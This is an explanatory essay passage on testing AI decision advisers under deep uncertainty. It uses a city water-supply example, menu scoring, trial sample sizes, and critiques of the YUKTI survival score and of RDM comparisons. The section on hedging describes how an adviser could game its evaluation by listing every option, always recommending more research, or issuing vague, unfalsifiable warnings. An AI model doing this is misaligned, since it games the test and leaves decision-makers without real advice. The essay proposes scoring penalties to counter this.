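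Four options form 15 possible menus, so a complete test with ten repeats takes only 150 questions. The tester has to tell the adviser to choose only from the listed options. Otherwise it might suggest a combination, such as a reservoir with a desalination site in reserve. That answer would count as a misreading under the theory, even if the council might prefer it to all the listed options.

### Stopping the adviser from winning by hedging

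An adviser that shows all four water options has a setwise regret of zero, since the best option is always on the list, but it has told the council nothing. Scoring lists by setwise regret alone would reward this. The tester should instead score the option that people choose from the list and add a charge for its length:

score = regret of the option people choose + charge × (number of options shown − 1)

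A lower score is better. If people could foresee the climate and always chose correctly, the largest regret would be 50 million dollars with the best one-option list, 5 million with the best two-option list, and zero with the best list of three or four. Any charge for extra options therefore makes four options worse than three. Three options are best if the charge is below 5 million dollars per extra option, two are best if it is between 5 and 45 million, and one is best if it is above 45 million.

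If people chose at random from all four options, their expected regret in a dry future would be 47.5 million, almost as much as the reservoir's 50 million. The list can therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on who uses it.

The charge should reflect a real cost. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose judging an adviser by how much it improves on the person's own decisions, minus the cost of dealing with its advice. They point out that having two radiologists read every scan improves accuracy, but that concerns about cost have kept the practice from spreading widely in the United States. In the water example, if engineers spend $300,000 assessing each extra option, the charge is 0.3 million, and a list of three is worth what it costs. The tester should also charge for advice to do more research, or an adviser could avoid ever being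 wrong by always recommending another study.

An adviser can also hedge by giving vague warnings. A warning such as "the reservoir may struggle if conditions are unfavourable" can never be wrong. The tester can turn each stated failure condition into ranges for the uncertain factors, then measure the condition's coverage and density in the unseen futures. A condition should score zero if two readers can't agree which futures it describes.

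The adviser warned earlier that the reservoir tends to fail when river flow drops by more than 12% and demand grows by more than 1.5% a year. In the original futures, this warning had 75% coverage and 83% density. Suppose that in 1,000 unseen futures, some of them with silt, the reservoir fails 250 times, and 140 of those failures are among the 175 futures that meet both conditions. Density is only slightly lower, at 80%, so the warning is still sound, but coverage has fallen to 56% because the adviser didn't account for silt. A hedging adviser could have warned only that the reservoir might fail "if river flow falls", which had 99% coverage in the original futures but only 25% density.

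### A trial with people

If the adviser passes these tests, the designer can find out whether it improves people's decisions. The tester assigns people at random to at least four groups:

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| No adviser | The background documents only |
| One answer | The expected-value option, with reasons |
| One robust answer | The best single robust option, with reasons |
| Set | Two to four options, with the conditions under which each fails |

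The test needs a group with no adviser because advice can do harm. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a survey that found 56 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 in which people with AI help did worse than they could have done alone. Comparing the two single-answer groups shows the effect of changing the recommended option while keeping the format the same.

The comparison between the last two groups is harder to interpret, because the set adds failure conditions as well as more options. If the set does better, the conditions alone might be the reason. A fifth group that sees one robust answer with its failure conditions would settle this.

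Each participant's score should be the average regret of their chosen option over all the unseen futures, because scoring it in one randomly drawn future would add a lot of luck. Some participants should also get a fact that the adviser lacks, such as a new survey of the river, and the tester should score them only in futures that fit that fact. A list of options is supposed to help these people most, so a trial without them could miss the list's main benefit.

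The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, the calculation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

If regret varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 million dollars, this trial could detect a difference of 8 million dollars between two groups with 393 people in each of its four groups, or 1,572 in total. That sample size is for one comparison chosen in advance. Testing all six pairs of groups with a standard correction for multiple comparisons would take about 606 people per group.

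A trial needs fewer people if each person decides several problems. With five problems each and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's results, about 173 people per group are enough. Recruiting even that many city engineers would be hard, so most trials will probably use members of the public, who may lack the knowledge needed to choose well from a list.

### YUKTI: how often a plan survives its own assumptions

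Mishra (2026), in *YUKTI*, describes a system that aims to do much of what a robust adviser needs, and tests it against simpler methods. It starts from the observation that a language model has to invent numbers to turn a description into a plan. YUKTI is designed to keep track of how uncertain those numbers are:

1. A language model turns the user's description into possible actions, goals, limits and formulas that connect them.
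2. Each uncertain number gets a range of plausible values and a label that says whether it was given, assumed or taken from a benchmark.
3. A program finds a pool of good plans using the best guesses.
4. It redraws the numbers many times, sometimes replacing a formula as well, and rescores every plan.
5. It gives each plan a survival score, the share of draws in which the plan stays within the limits and no other plan dominates it.
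6. It drops the plans with below-median survival and picks the one that comes closest to the ideal on all goals together.

The most impressive result comes from a synthetic test about cancer screening. Randomised trials had measured how much each of three interventions, such as text-message reminders, raises attendance, but not how well they work together. The simple plan was based on adding up the three effects, and it used all three interventions at full strength. In the simulation, the interventions partly duplicated one another. Over 800 runs, mean regret was 1.091 for the simple plan and 0.021 for the robust plan, which used only one intervention. Tail regret was 1.471 for the simple plan and 0.114 for the robust plan.

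This is largely because Mishra set the robust method to assume, in half of its draws, that combining measures brings diminishing returns, which is the kind of error the test contained. The simple plan did not include that assumption. The test therefore shows that allowing for an error helps when someone has guessed what kind of error it is. A more informative version would also include worlds in which the measures reinforce one another, where using only one could be the serious mistake. The same problem affects Mishra's comparison with a reasoning model, which had a regret of 1.03 after adding up the separate effects. The model could have produced a different plan if it had been told that the effects might overlap.

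The mathematical guarantee has a separate weakness. Mishra proves that:

average regret = (1 − survival) × average regret when the option is not the best

Survival in this theorem means the share of draws in which an option is the best in the pool on one overall value, but in the method an option survives whenever no other option dominates it. The two definitions agree when there is only one goal and can differ widely when there are several. In the middle future, the reservoir has the highest payoff and desalination leaves more water in the river, so neither dominates the other. If redrawing the numbers changes them only slightly, both score 100% for survival in the method. If that 100% were used in the theorem, it would imply that neither option can cause any regret, yet a council that values a percentage point of summer flow at $1 million would lose $15 million by choosing the reservoir.

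The plans that YUKTI selected in its demonstrations had survival scores of 0.95 to 1.00, while the numerical check of the theorem used a score of 0.24. A score of 0.97 does not mean there is a 97% chance that the plan is the best one.

Even the theorem's version gives little information about how badly an option fails. If the probabilities of the wet, middle and dry futures are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the intake is the best option 45% of the time and the reservoir 30%, but the intake has the higher average regret, at $29 million compared with $26 million. In the screening test, the robust plan was also the one with the best results in the worst quarter of cases, so its success is stronger evidence for choosing plans by that measure than for using the survival score.

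Mishra also tried the worst-quarter rule on 41,188 real marketing calls by a Portuguese bank. The task was to choose, for each of 25 groups of customers, whether to call a mobile or a landline and how often. The program learned from 60% of the records and scored its choices on the rest, averaging over 12 random splits:

| Rule | Customers who said yes |
|---|---|
| What the bank did | 11.4% |
| Simple plan: highest estimated rate | 14.6% |
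| Robust plan: best worst-quarter estimate | 15.2% |
| Perfect hindsight | 17.4% |

The robust plan beat the bank's own choices by 34%, but the simple plan achieved most of that gain, and robustness added about 4%. The robust plan's predicted results were also closer to its actual results, too high by 2.0 percentage points instead of 2.6, as one would expect from the optimizer's curse.

The bank did not randomise these calls, so if it tended to call its more promising customers on mobiles, part of the apparent advantage of mobiles would come from the customers. Random splits also let the program learn from calls made after the ones it was scored on, which an adviser in real use could not do. Mishra therefore also trained it on earlier calls and tested it on later ones. The success rate had roughly tripled between the two periods, and the robust plan got 21.4%, worse than the 24.7% for what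 the bank had done.

The bank test also did not use a language model, because the rates came from the records. Mishra says the paper does not benchmark the step in which a language model turns a description into formulas, which is where a wrong assumption is most likely to enter. The survival score compares only plans already in the pool, so it cannot detect a better plan that nobody listed.

In a simulated drug-marketing problem, only 312 of 1,296 possible plans met the legal and company limits, and the plan with the highest predicted score was not one of them. A tester should therefore check whether a recommendation is allowed before calculating its regret. In another simulation, an early action changed how well a later one worked. The scores for the separate stages made one plan look 96% robust, but it had almost no chance of being the best plan overall, so a tester has to score an adaptive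 pathway as a whole.

### How researchers have tested the planning methods

The methods behind such advisers have mostly been tested in simulations that their developers built. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared approaches to a problem in which a town wants to allow some pollution without ruining its lake. They tested maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and three versions of robustness: giving up some performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, doing acceptably in a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. The three robust approaches led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options.

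ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise, uses a simplified lake pollution problem to show why a town might prefer a cautious strategy to one that trusts its best estimate. The town estimates that the lake turns cloudy at a pollution level of about 0.8, but the true level could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Trusting the estimate scores 293 points less than the cautious strategy if the true level is 0.3, and only 8 points more if it is 0.9. With just these two cases and two strategies, the town should trust the estimate only if it thinks 0.9 is more than about 37 times as likely as 0.3.

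The lopsided result depends heavily on the assumption that a cloudy lake loses 10 points a year, while the trusting strategy's initial pollution gains 0.31 points. The lab's author also guessed the cautious strategy's settings from a chart and could not fully reproduce the original results. Simulations like this are good for showing when robustness helps, but they can't show how often real decisions resemble the lake problem.

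Other studies have compared the robust methods with one another. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied RDM and info-gap to greenhouse gas emissions and got similar but not identical recommendations. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) tried RDM and adaptive pathways on the imaginary Waas river. RDM tested 14 policies in 70,000 simulations and ended with a single adaptive plan. The pathways method searched 1,000 routes in 200,000 simulations and ended with 11. Only one solution, raising the dikes to withstand a once-in-1,000-years river flow, appeared in both analyses.

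The RDM plan performed comparably to the 11 pathways on the pathways method's own measures, so the conflict is smaller than it seems. Kwakkel and colleagues were more concerned that RDM requires many choices from the analyst and gives no direct guidance on them. Two teams could follow the method faithfully and recommend different plans. With an AI adviser, a tester can easily measure this by running the whole analysis 50 times and counting how often the plan changes.

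Tests with people have mostly measured what they like or choose. For *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments on scenario discovery and interviewed experts. Participants liked conditions that combined several factors if combining them made the conditions simpler and more accurate, but mainly when the factors were similar in kind. The experts found traditional written scenarios easier to understand, but thought the computer-generated ones were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing. In their fishery experiment, Gong and colleagues went further by recording which strategies people chose.

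### Why results from real decisions can't settle it

RDM's developers have written that its advantage over traditional methods "must be empirically tested". Mogensen and Thorstad quote this and consider the methods too young to have a track record. They add that past failures of forecasting can't substitute for one, because those failures don't favour robust satisficing over any other alternative to forecasting.

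Kwakkel and colleagues distinguish between the written plan, the process of drafting it and its performance after people carry it out. Their comparison covers the first two. Performance is much harder to judge because we can't tell good advice from luck by one outcome. If the city builds the reservoir and the climate turns wet, no one can observe what would have happened in a dry future.

Many cities could in principle provide the missing comparison. Suppose half of them build the intake and half the reservoir, and the true probabilities are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so that the reservoir is better by 3 million dollars on average. Payoffs vary so much that detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 3,150 cities in each group, if their climates were independent. But a dry century would hit many real cities at once, so thousands of cities might provide little more evidence than a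 few.

Some parts of the advice are easier to check. The water company will never know how the intake would have performed, but if river flow and demand ever pass the limits in the adviser's warning, the company can see whether the reservoir falls short.
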